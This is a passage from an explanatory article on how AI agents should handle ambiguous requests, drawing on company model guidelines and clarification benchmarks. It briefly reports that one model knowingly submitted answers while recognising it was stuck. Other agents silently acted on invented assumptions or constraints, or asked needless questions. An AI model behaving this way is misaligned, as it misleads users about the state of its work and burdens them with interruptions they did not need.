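The email example is stricter than the report files example because the user explicitly asked for deletion. That leaves little doubt about the action, but the model could still be wrong about which emails count as promotional. OpenAI's preferred response adds a question to the safer action, so it also interrupts the user.

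OpenAI gives these instructions different levels of authority. The advice on when to ask is a guideline, which a developer can override even by implication. In one example, a developer asks for a program to be translated and tells the model to output only code, so the model shouldn't ask where the program will run. The requirement to limit irreversible side effects is a root rule, which neither developers nor users can override, so it still applies when a developer has stopped the model from asking questions and it has to guess.

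The text also warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could lead them to approve everything automatically. Each needless question would then make later answers less reliable, possibly to the point of being useless.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and puts more emphasis on interpretation. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want, read their requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several options, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed.

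Claude's guidelines count unnecessary questions on simple agentic tasks as a fault. They also give a case where Claude could keep two readings open. A company has told Claude to respond only in formal English, and a customer writes in French. The company may have wanted replies in English, or it may have wanted formality and not thought about other languages. If nothing else in the instructions settles this, Claude might reply formally in both English and French.

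An agent that always chose the most plausible interpretation would delete the drafts even if that reading were only 60% likely. But a split that close arguably counts as genuine ambiguity, in which case Claude should ask. Askell and colleagues also say Claude shouldn't take actions that could cause severe or irreversible harm, even on request. Claude could therefore reach the same decision as an agent that calculates expected losses, but the decision would depend on Claude's judgement of what counts as genuine ambiguity or serious harm.

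Both companies deliberately leave room for judgement. Askell and colleagues generally prefer it to strict rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's advice on side effects as a set of considerations to balance, rejects a single mechanical rule, and acknowledges that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the Spec. Developers can still use the arithmetic to check a model's judgements for inconsistencies, such as asking about a harmless summary but not about a permanent deletion.

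### If the probabilities are skewed

The rule depends on probabilities that may come from the same model whose samples favour one reading too strongly. Unequal losses protect against some of this overconfidence. Suppose 60% of workers want deletion but the model's estimate is 92%. The expected losses then appear to be 4 for deleting, 1.84 for archiving and 1 for asking, so the agent still asks. But if the model's estimate is 99%, the expected loss from deleting appears to be only 0.5, and the agent deletes the drafts even though the true expected loss is 20.

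The best protection is to require outside evidence before the agent takes an action that could do serious harm. For example, a developer could cap the model's own confidence at 95%. The agent would then calculate an expected loss of at least 2.5 from deleting, and would delete without asking only if records of past requests justified a higher probability. To be 95% confident that more than 98% of workers mean deletion, the developer would need about 150 past requests that all meant it, because 0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05.

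LookOut had some outside evidence of this kind. Its first classifier learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar, and it kept learning from whether people opened the calendar after reading a message. Deng and colleagues instead use one model both to ask questions and to score the resulting change in belief. They know the true goal during training, so the scoring isn't entirely circular. If the model starts out confident in the wrong reading, a question that corrects it earns a high score. But once the agent is in use, nobody can supply the true goal, so the developer still needs to check the model's confidence against what people turn out to want.

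### If the losses are guesses

Nobody can know that losing the drafts is exactly 25 times as bad as having to delete them later, but an agent that acts without stating any losses still implies some. If it deletes the drafts at 60/40 odds in favor of deletion, it is treating a wrong deletion as less than 1.5 times as bad as a wrong archiving. Writing the numbers down lets someone object to them. Horvitz similarly notes that a designer can set thresholds directly, but they still imply a view of the losses.

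The estimated losses often don't have to be accurate. Only their ratios matter, since multiplying every loss by ten wouldn't change the choice. In the report-files case, archiving is better than deleting as long as the loss from a wrong deletion is more than 3, so the estimate of 50 could be 16 times too high without affecting that choice. The choice between asking and archiving is more sensitive to errors, with losses of 1 and 1.2, but the two are so close that getting it slightly wrong would add little loss.

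A large error in the estimated losses can still matter. If the drafts contain personal information that the law requires the office to delete, the loss from archiving them by mistake might be 40 instead of 2. The expected loss from archiving would then be 24, and asking would be far better. An agent is more likely to avoid this mistake by checking the office's rules than by refining its estimate of the worker's inconvenience.

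People can also set the trade-offs themselves. LookOut let users enter their own utilities or choose the two thresholds for asking and acting. Zhang and Choi suggest a method for developers who can't put a number on the harm of an interruption. The developer limits how often the system can ask, such as on 10% of requests, and the system asks where it expects clarification to help most. This suits requests with similar stakes. If the stakes vary, the system should rank the requests by the value of an answer, or it may use up its questions on low-stakes summaries.

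### If the right reading isn't on the list

The agent assigns no probability to a reading it hasn't thought of, so that reading can't affect the total. For example, the worker might have wanted the agent to rename the drafts, or to remove only duplicates. The agent can allow for such readings by setting aside some probability for "something else" and estimating how each action would turn out if the request meant something unexpected.

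Suppose the agent thinks there is a 99% probability that the worker meant deletion and a 1% probability that they meant archiving. Deleting has an expected loss of 0.5, so it is better than asking. If the agent instead gives 3% to "something else" and assumes that deletion would be just as harmful there, the probability that the worker meant deletion falls to 96%. Deleting then has an expected loss of 2, and the agent should ask. Its question should allow for other answers, because a choice between "delete" and "archive" might leave out what the worker wanted.

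The same allowance makes little difference to the summary. With 5% for an unexpected audience and the rest still divided 80/20, the expected loss is 0.72 for committing, 0.55 for writing both versions, and still 1 for asking. The allowance therefore discourages actions that would be harmful under almost any unexpected reading, without making the agent ask about everything. Developers have to guess its size at first, but they can improve the guess by recording how often people correct the agent with a reading that wasn't on its list.

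### If the same people keep losing out

Because the rule minimises the average loss, it can fail the same minority every time, as a fixed default does. Suppose 100 people request the summary and providing a second version isn't worthwhile. If the agent always writes for colleagues, 20 people lose 3 points each, for a total of 60. If it always asks, all 100 lose 1 point each, for a total of 100, so under the rule it writes for colleagues.

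It doesn't always favour the majority. In the report-files case, the agent doesn't delete because the 40% who want archiving have much more to lose. It neglects people who lose a little each time but lose repeatedly. OpenAI's instruction to assume that users have goals similar to those of "an average, reasonable human being" could have this effect, since someone who is unusual in one respect may be unusual in others.

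Averages can also hide how much a clarifying question would help people who intend a rare reading. Zhang and Choi tested this by giving GPT-3, a much older model, ambiguous factual questions and clarifications based on their known readings. When they sampled readings to reflect what people usually meant, clarification raised the share of correct answers from 51.8% to 61.8%. When every reading counted equally, the share rose from 22.7% to 40.8%. The second comparison gives rare readings more weight than they have in practice, so it would be a poor basis for deciding when to ask, but it helps show who benefits.

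The best remedy is to treat one person's requests as related. If a researcher will ask for ten summaries and quietly rewrite any that are wrong, guessing "colleagues" every time has an expected loss of 6, while asking once and remembering the answer has a loss of 1. For a new user, the agent can also limit the harm it risks under any plausible reading, even if the average loss is low. OpenAI similarly advises agents that remain uncertain to make assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible scenarios. When setting the losses, the developer has to make a value judgement about how much inconvenience the majority should accept to spare a few people a larger loss.

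## Asking a useful question at the right time

A clarifying question is more useful when it names the choice the agent faces. An agent told to "Clean up the old report files" may not know whether to delete the drafts or archive them. If it asks "Can you give more details?", the worker has to guess which detail is missing, and they may have no idea, because the request seemed complete when they typed it. Asking "Delete the drafts or archive them?" also interrupts the worker once, but they can answer in one word.

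A question is worth asking if different answers would lead the agent to different actions, the person can answer it, and the agent can't find the answer itself. Many questions about the report files fail at least one of these tests.

| Question | Would the answer change what the agent does? | Can the worker answer it? | Does the agent need the worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can you give more details? | Only if the worker guesses which detail | Not reliably | Yes |
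| Delete the drafts or archive them? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are any drafts more than two years old? | Yes | Perhaps | No, it can list the folder |
| Does the archive software keep earlier versions? | Possibly | Probably not | No, it can read the manual |
| Should I start with the oldest drafts? | No | Yes | Yes |

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar filter for coding agents. A model lists possible questions about a programming request, with two plausible answers to each, and drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs per answer, runs all six on the same inputs, and keeps the question only if the two groups of programs give different results. At least two programs in a group have to agree on a result, so a bug in one program is less likely to look like a real difference.

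They tested four models on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, with a limit of five questions each. When the models decided for themselves what to ask, 42% of their questions matched ones that the benchmark lists as necessary, but they asked only 19% of the necessary questions. With the filter and a wider search for candidates, 45% of their questions matched, and they asked 38% of the necessary ones. In tests with GPT-5-mini, removing the check for questions that the request already answers cut the share of useful questions from 36% to 26%. Rereading the request is therefore an easy way to avoid wasted questions.

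### Choosing the question that removes the most doubt

When several questions pass these tests, an agent can compare their expected information gain, which is the average amount by which the answer would reduce the entropy of the possible readings:

gain = H(before) − Σ P(answer) × H(after that answer)

Suppose the report-files request has four readings.

| Reading | Probability |
|---|---|
| Delete only the drafts | 40% |
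| Archive only the drafts | 30% |
| Archive everything old | 20% |
| Delete everything old | 10% |

The entropy is 1.28. The agent could ask "Delete or archive?", which splits the readings evenly:

1. There is a 50% chance that the worker answers "delete". The two remaining readings then have probabilities of 80% and 20%, with an entropy of 0.50.
2. There is a 50% chance that the worker answers "archive". The remaining readings are then at 60% and 40%, with an entropy of 0.67.
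3. The average entropy after the answer is 0.59, so the gain is 1.28 − 0.59 = 0.69.

The agent could instead ask, "Should I delete everything old, including the finished reports?" A "yes" would settle the matter, but its probability is only 10%. A "no" would leave three readings with an entropy of 1.06. The average remaining entropy is 0.9 × 1.06 = 0.95, so the gain is 0.33, less than half the gain from the other question.

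Like entropy, information gain doesn't measure how bad each mistake would be. When some mistakes are much worse than others, an agent should instead choose the question that most reduces expected loss.

Deng and colleagues trained a small question-asking model on information gain, so that it asks only when the answer should reduce doubt about the person's goal. In customer-service tests for a shop and an airline, it raised the average success rate of five agents from 23.6% to 27.3% while asking 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model almost five times as large, which asked 2.6 questions per task, the rate fell slightly, from 23.6% to 23.0%. The trained model's gain came mostly from the 50 airline tasks, where success rose by 5.4 percentage points. On the 115 shop tasks it rose by 1.4 points, or fewer than two tasks per agent.

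They also varied the maximum number of questions an agent could ask. One agent's success rate rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% at an intermediate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. They suggest that needless exchanges distract the agent. If so, excess questions can lower its success rate even when the person doesn't mind answering them.

### Asking for what people know

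The most useful missing detail may be one the person can't supply. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied this in *Asking What Matters*, using software bug reports. They had GPT-5 rewrite real reports without certain kinds of information, then gave an agent 700 of the shortened versions. The agent fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

They used Shapley values, which average a factor's contribution over different combinations of the other factors, to estimate how much each kind of information mattered. The table shows each kind's share of the total.

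| Missing information | Example | Share of estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Error information | The error message | 34% |
| Implementation details | Which function to change | 18% |
| Version and environment | The version of Python | 16% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | The command that triggers it | 14% |
| Expected behaviour | The correct output | 11% |
| External references | Another library's documentation | 7% |

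The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap, and it applies to one agent fixing bugs. But it suggests that an agent should ask what went wrong before asking what the person wanted to happen instead.

A question counted as answerable if the full report contained the answer and the shortened one didn't. Answerable questions tended to ask for something the user could see or do, such as copying an error message, giving a version number, or running a command and pasting the output. Unanswerable questions were often about the software's internal workings or the effects of redesigning it. Implementation details rank second in the table, but many people who report a bug wouldn't know which function to change.

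By this measure, only 37% of GPT-5's questions were answerable. It asked an average of 5.1 questions per report, so about two could bring in new information. Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained a much smaller model to favour answerable questions about the kinds of information that mattered most. In a test on 250 reports, the agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions, 35.6% with GPT-5's questions and 36.8% with the small model's. The last two results differ by only three bugs, so the small model did about as well as GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions, an average of 3.0 per report.

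When they left answerability out of the training, the share of bugs the agent fixed fell to 24.4%, and they conclude that unanswerable questions are actively harmful. Their other results make this less certain. GPT-5 Nano's questions were answerable about as often as those of the model trained without answerability, at 34%, yet the agent fixed 29.6% of the bugs with them.

### Before the work starts or during it

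Information usually loses value as an agent works, because the agent has already acted without it. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how quickly this happens. On 84 tasks from the LHAW benchmark, they prevented agents from asking questions and supplied the missing detail at a set point, ranging from 10% to 90% of the number of steps the agent took with full instructions. The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three runs succeeded.

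| Missing detail | Known from the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Input, tool tasks | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Goal, code repair | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Input, code repair | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Constraint, code repair | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

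"Goal", "input" and "constraint" mean the same here as in the LHAW checklist. On the tool tasks, knowing the goal early improved results by almost 40 percentage points, but most of that benefit was gone by 30% of the way through the task. Information about inputs lost its value more gradually. On a third benchmark, which covers office tasks, agents succeeded too rarely to show a clear pattern, even with full instructions.

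Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint of a task is worse than none. The table supports this only for clarification of inputs on tool tasks, and mainly at the 90% point. In code repair, information was better than none even at the latest point in the table. Each row covers only 18 to 31 combinations of task and model, which may explain why the values in some rows fall and then rise.

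They explain the decline with a simple bound:

V(t) ≤ V(0) × (1 − C(t))

V(t) is the value of the missing detail at time t, and C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on it. If 60% of the actions depended on the detail, at most 40% of its original value remains. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. Code is often easy to rewrite, which may be why late information remained useful in code repair.

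This favours asking early, but an agent may need to look around before it knows what to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 database questions with missing, ambiguous or contradictory details. It asked about 61% of these gaps when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the task description. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" may seem clear until the agent finds that nothing in the database defines "quick".

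An agent can get the benefits of both by inspecting first, then asking, and only then making changes. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with one in which agents could ask questions throughout the work. The 100 tasks came from real software jobs on Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and another model played the client. GPT-5.6 Luna completed 49% of the tasks when it had to finish asking before it wrote code, and 26% when it could also ask while coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%. The researchers suggest that agents confused old assumptions with new answers when they asked questions while coding. They made this comparison with only these two models, which were among the weaker ones in the study, so a stronger model might handle late answers better.

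For the report files, the agent could list the folder first. If the cut-off turns out to matter, it could then ask about the cut-off and deletion together, before moving any files.

By default, agents often ask later than this. In 300 sessions of office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

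### How well coding agents ask

Agents often fail to ask because they have already settled the ambiguity with an assumption. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven coding agents on 2,250 ambiguous versions of programming problems. When an agent had only one turn, the most common failure was to write code based on an unstated assumption. In one example, an agent assumes that "clean up" means deleting every row with a missing value. Another example is a request to organise a list by "id". One agent asked whether this meant sorting and in which order, while CodeLlama-70B sorted the list in ascending order without asking. Agents also failed by inventing constraints or making general requests for more details.

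In longer conversations, the best agent, GPT5-Coder, recovered 95% of the missing technical details, taking an average of 1.5 turns for each. Qwen2.5-Coder recovered 64% and needed 2.4 turns, because it tended to ask about one detail and identify the next only after getting an answer. Aider, a coding tool that also ran on GPT-5, recovered only 40%, so the software and instructions around a model seem to matter as well as the model.

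Newer models still leave many gaps. On SWE-Clar's client jobs, agents chose when to stop asking questions. When they stopped, the client had fully disclosed only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the first request, depending on the model. GPT-6 Astra, the best of nine models, completed 67% of the tasks. Agents can work out some of the remaining requirements from the files they receive, but the missing answers still matter.

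| Model | No questions | Could ask first | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Even after getting an answer, an agent may still use it incorrectly. When Li and colleagues tested the agents on requirements the client had fully explained, 3% to 6% of the agents' answers were wrong and another 2% to 15% were incomplete. *ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had agents build 480 software projects from vague descriptions. Agents that uncovered more of the hidden requirements didn't necessarily pass more tests, because they also had to remember the answers and turn them into working code.

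None of these success rates penalises an agent for asking too much. HiL-Bench addresses this with Ask-F1, which combines precision, the share of questions that target a real gap, with recall, the share of gaps that the agent asks about:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 80% but its precision is only 8%, so its score is 14.5%. An agent that asked five questions and resolved the same four gaps would score 80%.

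HiL-Bench has 300 tasks with three to five gaps each. The table shows results for models from early 2026, counting a task as a success if at least one of three runs succeeded.

| Model and task | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, databases | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, databases | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
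| GPT-5.4, databases | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, code | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, code | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, code | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |

GPT-5.4 usually went ahead without noticing the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more of them in databases, but in 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues attribute to poor alignment with the task, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway.

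The large drops in success partly reflect the benchmark's design. An agent has to resolve every gap to pass, and the researchers chose gaps that it couldn't guess or look up. If an agent had an independent 60% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four only 13% of the time. A real task may have one important gap and several harmless ones.

Scale Labs notes on the benchmark's results page that agents that ask better questions don't always complete more tasks. On the coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest Ask-F1 in the table but the highest success rate. Ask-F1 also counts every gap equally, so an agent could score well while missing the one gap that would lead it to delete the wrong files.

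### What questions cost the person

A question takes time to answer and can also break a worker's concentration. Gulati and colleagues cite earlier experiments with people, which found that the harm from an interruption depends on when it comes. If the worker has gone home and the agent waits until morning for a reply, the delay may matter more than the interruption. While it waits, the agent can do work that every reading of the request requires.

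Combining questions reduces interruptions. The agent should ask "Delete or archive?" and "Only the drafts, or everything old?" in the same message because it needs both answers. "Which archive folder?" can wait, since it matters only if the worker chooses archiving. Fang and colleagues found that reconsidering the remaining questions after each answer raised the share of useful questions from 22% to 45%, but the share of necessary questions that agents asked fell from 50% to 38%. Part of this change came from the limit of five questions.

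The habit of approving everything, which OpenAI's Model Spec warns about, makes a "yes" weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the worker wants the drafts deleted, and the agent asks "Delete these drafts?" If workers who want archiving still click "yes" 20% of the time out of habit, the probability that a "yes" really means deletion is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 88%

This is below the 96% at which deleting becomes better than archiving, so the agent should archive even after the worker approves deletion. A "yes" would justify deleting only if fewer than 6% of the workers who want archiving said it out of habit. Asking "Delete or archive?" is safer because the worker can't answer it with "yes", though a hurried worker might still pick whichever option comes first.

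Asking someone a question they can't answer may do more harm than just interrupting them needlessly. A person who doesn't know how long the office has to keep drafts might guess "a year", and the agent would then treat the guess as a fact. Offering "I don't know" as an option makes this less likely, and if the person chooses it, the agent knows to look elsewhere.

### What simulated users can't show

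Most of these studies used a language model or a script in place of the person, or supplied the missing detail automatically. This lets researchers repeat thousands of conversations under the same conditions, but a simulated user doesn't lose concentration, leave or tire of questions. So the results can show which questions help an agent finish a task, but not how many questions people would tolerate.

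The design of the simulated user also determines which questions seem useful. Deng and colleagues used a strict simulated user in training, because a user that revealed the goal in reply to any question would have rewarded vague questions. In HiL-Bench, a question about anything other than a planted gap gets the reply "irrelevant question", even if a real colleague would find it sensible. Vijayvargiya and colleagues assume that users know everything in their original bug report and nothing more, but a real user might know more or be able to find out.

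Simulated users make mistakes. In SWE-Clar, a second model reviewed the simulated client's replies before the agent saw them. It returned the first drafts of replies to 561 of 4,418 questions for revision, and just over half of those drafts were wrong. Real clients have no such reviewer, and they can change their minds. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) varies the user across three simulated personas, but these are still models of how people behave.

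SWE-Clar provides some evidence from people, drawn from the original conversations between clients and freelancers. On average, 69% of the requirements that came up after the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. This fits with asking early, but it doesn't show that the early questions led to better software.

*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) tested questions on working programmers. Each participant completed one task with Aporia, a tool that raises design decisions for the programmer to settle, and another with Claude Code, which asks questions only sporadically. The researchers varied the order of the tools and interviewed the participants afterwards. They wanted to know whether Aporia helped people discover decisions they hadn't considered and understand the code the agent wrote. A simulated user given the complete requirements can't show either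 benefit, because it has no decisions left to discover.

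## Giving an answer that covers several readings

A system that finds several readings of a request can also answer straight away and show the person what else they might have meant. Suppose a manager asks an AI system with access to the company's accounts, "How much did sales grow?", without saying since when. Sales in the latest quarter, July to September 2026, were £1.26 million. The manager could want to compare that figure with any of three earlier periods.

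| Base period | Sales then | Growth since |
|---|---|---|
| Previous quarter | £1.20 million | 5% |
| Same quarter last year | £1.05 million | 20% |
| First quarter of the current sales plan, early 2024 | £0.90 million | 40% |

Several kinds of answer avoid both a question and a silent choice.

| Form | Example | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| One answer with the assumption stated | "Sales grew 20% from the same quarter last year." | One reading is much likelier than the others, and a wrong guess does little harm |
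| An answer for each reading | "Sales grew 5% from last quarter, 20% from last year and 40% since the plan began." | Two or three readings are plausible, and each answer is short |
| Alternative drafts | A cautious and an upbeat paragraph about growth for the annual report | The person will recognise what they want when they see it |
| A range | "Between 12 and 15 shops grew strongly, depending on where 'strongly' starts." | A vague word leaves a cut-off open |
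| A result that holds under every reading | "Sales grew by at least 5%, whichever of the three periods you use." | The person needs only the conclusion that the readings share |

A range suits vague words, because every cut-off in between is also a possible meaning, but it doesn't suit the base period. "Between 5% and 40%" suggests that growth might have been 30%, which is wrong for all three periods. The average of the three figures, about 22%, is also wrong for all three. Averaging works in Rubin's rule because the results all estimate the same quantity, whereas these figures are correct answers to three different questions.

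### Completing the request in several ways

The test for whether a gap matters can also produce the answer. The system writes out the request in full for each plausible reading, such as "How much did sales grow between July–September 2025 and July–September 2026?", and answers each version with the same data and method. It gives a single answer if the results agree, and otherwise says which detail changes the result. Multiple imputation also fills a gap in several ways and analyzes each version, but it averages the results instead of comparing them.

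The three answers to the manager's question differ, so the system might reply, "Sales grew 20% from the same quarter last year. They grew 5% from last quarter and 40% since the sales plan began."

If the manager had only asked whether sales grew, "yes" would be enough, because it would be the right answer under all three versions. But if sales had been £1.40 million in the previous quarter, they would have fallen 10% in the latest one, and even the simpler question would need two answers.

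The request may have a second gap, since "sales" could mean revenue or the number of items sold, which turns three answers into six. *ConDABench* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, gives the example "What is the growth rate?", which leaves open both what grew and over what period. The system can keep the list short by checking separately whether each detail changes the answer. If revenue and items sold grew at about the same rate, it can state that it used revenue and give one answer for each period.

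Models can also make up a reading to justify a wrong answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check for this. A model lists possible answers to a question, writes a clarified question for each, and answers each clarified question several times. The method keeps an answer only if it is the most frequent response to its clarified question and comes up often enough. For example, "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" has the answer Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, so the model should give each answer again when the question names that film. In seven of twelve combinations of model and data set, this method recovered the set of answers better than the alternatives.

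Tang and colleagues count two readings with the same answer as one, which keeps lists short. But the person's next question may depend on which reading they meant, as with the question about the tallest building, so it can still help to state the assumption.

The check can't supply readings that the model hasn't learned or been given. A model that has learned only about the 2016 film will offer one name, and a system that hasn't been given the sales plan won't offer early 2024 as a starting point, even if everyone in the company uses it.

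Comparing answers can also help detect ambiguity. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) had Llama 2 models repeatedly list all plausible answers to a question, then used a small classifier to predict from the answers' frequencies whether the question was ambiguous. With the largest model, this method was right for 70.8% of questions about a conversation. Asking the same model directly whether a question was ambiguous was right for 47.0%, no better than chance. These are old models, but the advantage fits evidence that models often overlook gaps when asked about them directly.

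### How well models cover the readings

The AmbigQA data set (2020) recorded several answers to each ambiguous question, and ASQA (2022) added long answers that covered several readings. *Tree of Clarifications* (Kim, Kim and colleagues) produced these long answers by repeatedly splitting a question into clarified versions. Saparina and Lapata (2025) object in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that long answers tend to be wordy and don't state which reading each part belongs to.

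They instead trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, to give up to five answers and label each with its reading. One request was "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", where the budget could apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers. Training rewarded the model for covering more of the valid answers to ambiguous questions and penalised extra answers to clear ones. The table shows the share of ambiguous questions for which this model gave every valid answer, compared with the best of four models that did not have this training but were prompted to list the readings. The largest of those four had 235 billion parameters.

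| Type of question | Best untrained model | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| About a passage, within a conversation | 50.4% | 61.0% |
| About a database | 18.3% | 74.1% |
| About databases of a kind not used in training | 38.2% | 49.1% |

On the first kind of database question, the trained model also did much better than the earlier method from *Disambiguate First, Parse Later* (2025). That method writes out all the readings before answering any of them, and it gave every valid answer 30.5% of the time.

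The trained model also gave unnecessary answers. For clear questions about a passage, it usually included the correct answer, but only 40.7% of the answers it gave were correct. The figure was 74.7% for clear questions about databases, where the training could check answers by running them. When a model was trained simply to copy example answers, about 70% of its answers to questions about passages were correct, but it gave every valid answer to only 20.3% of the ambiguous ones.

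*AQuA* (Jang and Kim, 2026) tests whether models list several answers when they should, using questions about photographs, such as "What is this player doing right now?" for a picture of two baseball players. Jang and Kim say a model should list the answers when two or three are plausible and ask for clarification when many are. On questions where listing was best, GPT-5 did so 0.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 4.4%. A prompt explaining the options raised both to only about 11%, but training raised a 3-billion-parameter model to 82%.

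People don't entirely agree on where listing should stop. When three people judged each of 200 questions, the majority matched the scheme on 98 of the 100 that called for a direct answer. For those that called for a list or a clarifying question, it matched on only 32 of the 50 in each group. Much of the disagreement was about pictures with three or four plausible answers.

Newer models also tend to pick one answer. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ambiguous questions without mentioning the ambiguity, and a simulated user corrected any wrong assumptions. On factual questions, both models usually answered at once, and only about 31% of conversations had neither wrong assumptions nor needless questions. The models often chose the best-known possibility, such as the US over the UK or a film over a radio programme, even when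 the user meant something else. Telling GPT-5.4 to ask about any ambiguity reduced its wrong assumptions from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, but lengthened the average conversation from 1.9 to 4.2 turns.

These results don't show whether covering several readings would have worked better, because Dutta and colleagues count each answer in a list as a separate assumption. The manager's three growth figures would count as three assumptions, at least two of them wrong. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by contrast, counts answering each reading of an ambiguous question as a good response. Developers comparing scores across benchmarks therefore need to check how each one treats lists.

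### Whether people notice what a system assumed

A stated assumption helps only if the person reads it and realises it might be wrong. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an agent for the price of aquarium tickets for 50 children and 6 adults. The teacher checks the agent's steps, finds nothing wrong and has it buy the tickets. At the aquarium, the teacher has to pay a surcharge because the agent assumed all the children lived in the state. The price was correct for the request as written, and the teacher hadn't thought about residency.

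In one study, 48 people gave their beliefs about a data question before and after seeing analyses by an AI system. A single analysis with an extreme result tended to move people's beliefs towards that result. When people saw several defensible analyses, they relied less on the extreme one and ended closer to the middle of the possible results. Few people suggested specific alternatives unless the system showed them some. Several analyses took more effort to understand, though people also reported slightly more of the kind of effort that helps learning. Showing nine analyses instead of three brought little further benefit.

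Experts also tend to accept an agent's choices. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) describes a randomised study by Herdağdelen and colleagues in which each analyst's agent was randomly assigned preferences about how to do the analysis. The analysts followed their agents' preferences in 86% of choices, such as what to measure and how to make comparisons. Such choices can change the conclusion. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) reports that AI analysts with different preferences reach different but defensible conclusions from the same data.

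People may not realise how many details a model has settled. *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 638 conversations and found that people set most of the overall goals, but models contributed more to the detailed requirements. When ten people saw this kind of analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what shifted by nearly 2 points on a 5-point scale.

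People may check an answer less carefully after answering clarifying questions. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as buying a smart lock. Two of the three responses each person received broke one of the stated requirements. People who had first answered two clarifying questions were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the responses and accepted more of them unchanged, including those with errors. They were especially likely to miss an error on a topic that a question had covered. For instance, a response might meet someone's wish for professional installation but not their one-week deadline.

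An answer that covers several readings may keep people more alert, since it gives them something to compare, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test one. The evidence that alternatives improve judgement comes mainly from one small study of data analysis, and it doesn't show that people would choose to receive them. There is even less evidence about assumptions stated in a sentence. *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) calls it an open question how people respond to seeing a model's assumptions.

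### Words with no single meaning to recover

The manager who asked about sales probably had a period in mind. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" job applicant may not have a precise meaning in mind, and colleagues could reasonably disagree about what the word should mean. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a model settles on one of several legitimate meanings and so bypasses the discussion through which people would normally decide. They argue that this can do harm at three levels:

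- Process. People lose a chance to work out what they value, and the power to define a word passes from people who have to justify their decisions, such as judges, to the companies that build models.
- Output. People see fewer possible meanings, borderline cases disappear, and a value judgement looks like a fact. In 2023, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to identify library books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, which a "yes" or "no" would hide.
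- Ecosystem. One model's meaning can become the standard. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", for example, later studies may treat its labels as correct.

People settle the meaning of contested words all the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that it is different when a model does it, because one model can apply the same choice to a huge number of requests, its polished answers look final, and there is usually no way to appeal.

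Agreement between models wouldn't remove their concern, and might add to it by making a contested meaning look settled. Comparing answers therefore takes more care when a word's meaning is contested. Ten identical answers may only reflect the model's default definition, but getting the same answer under three different definitions shows that the disagreement over meaning doesn't affect this case.

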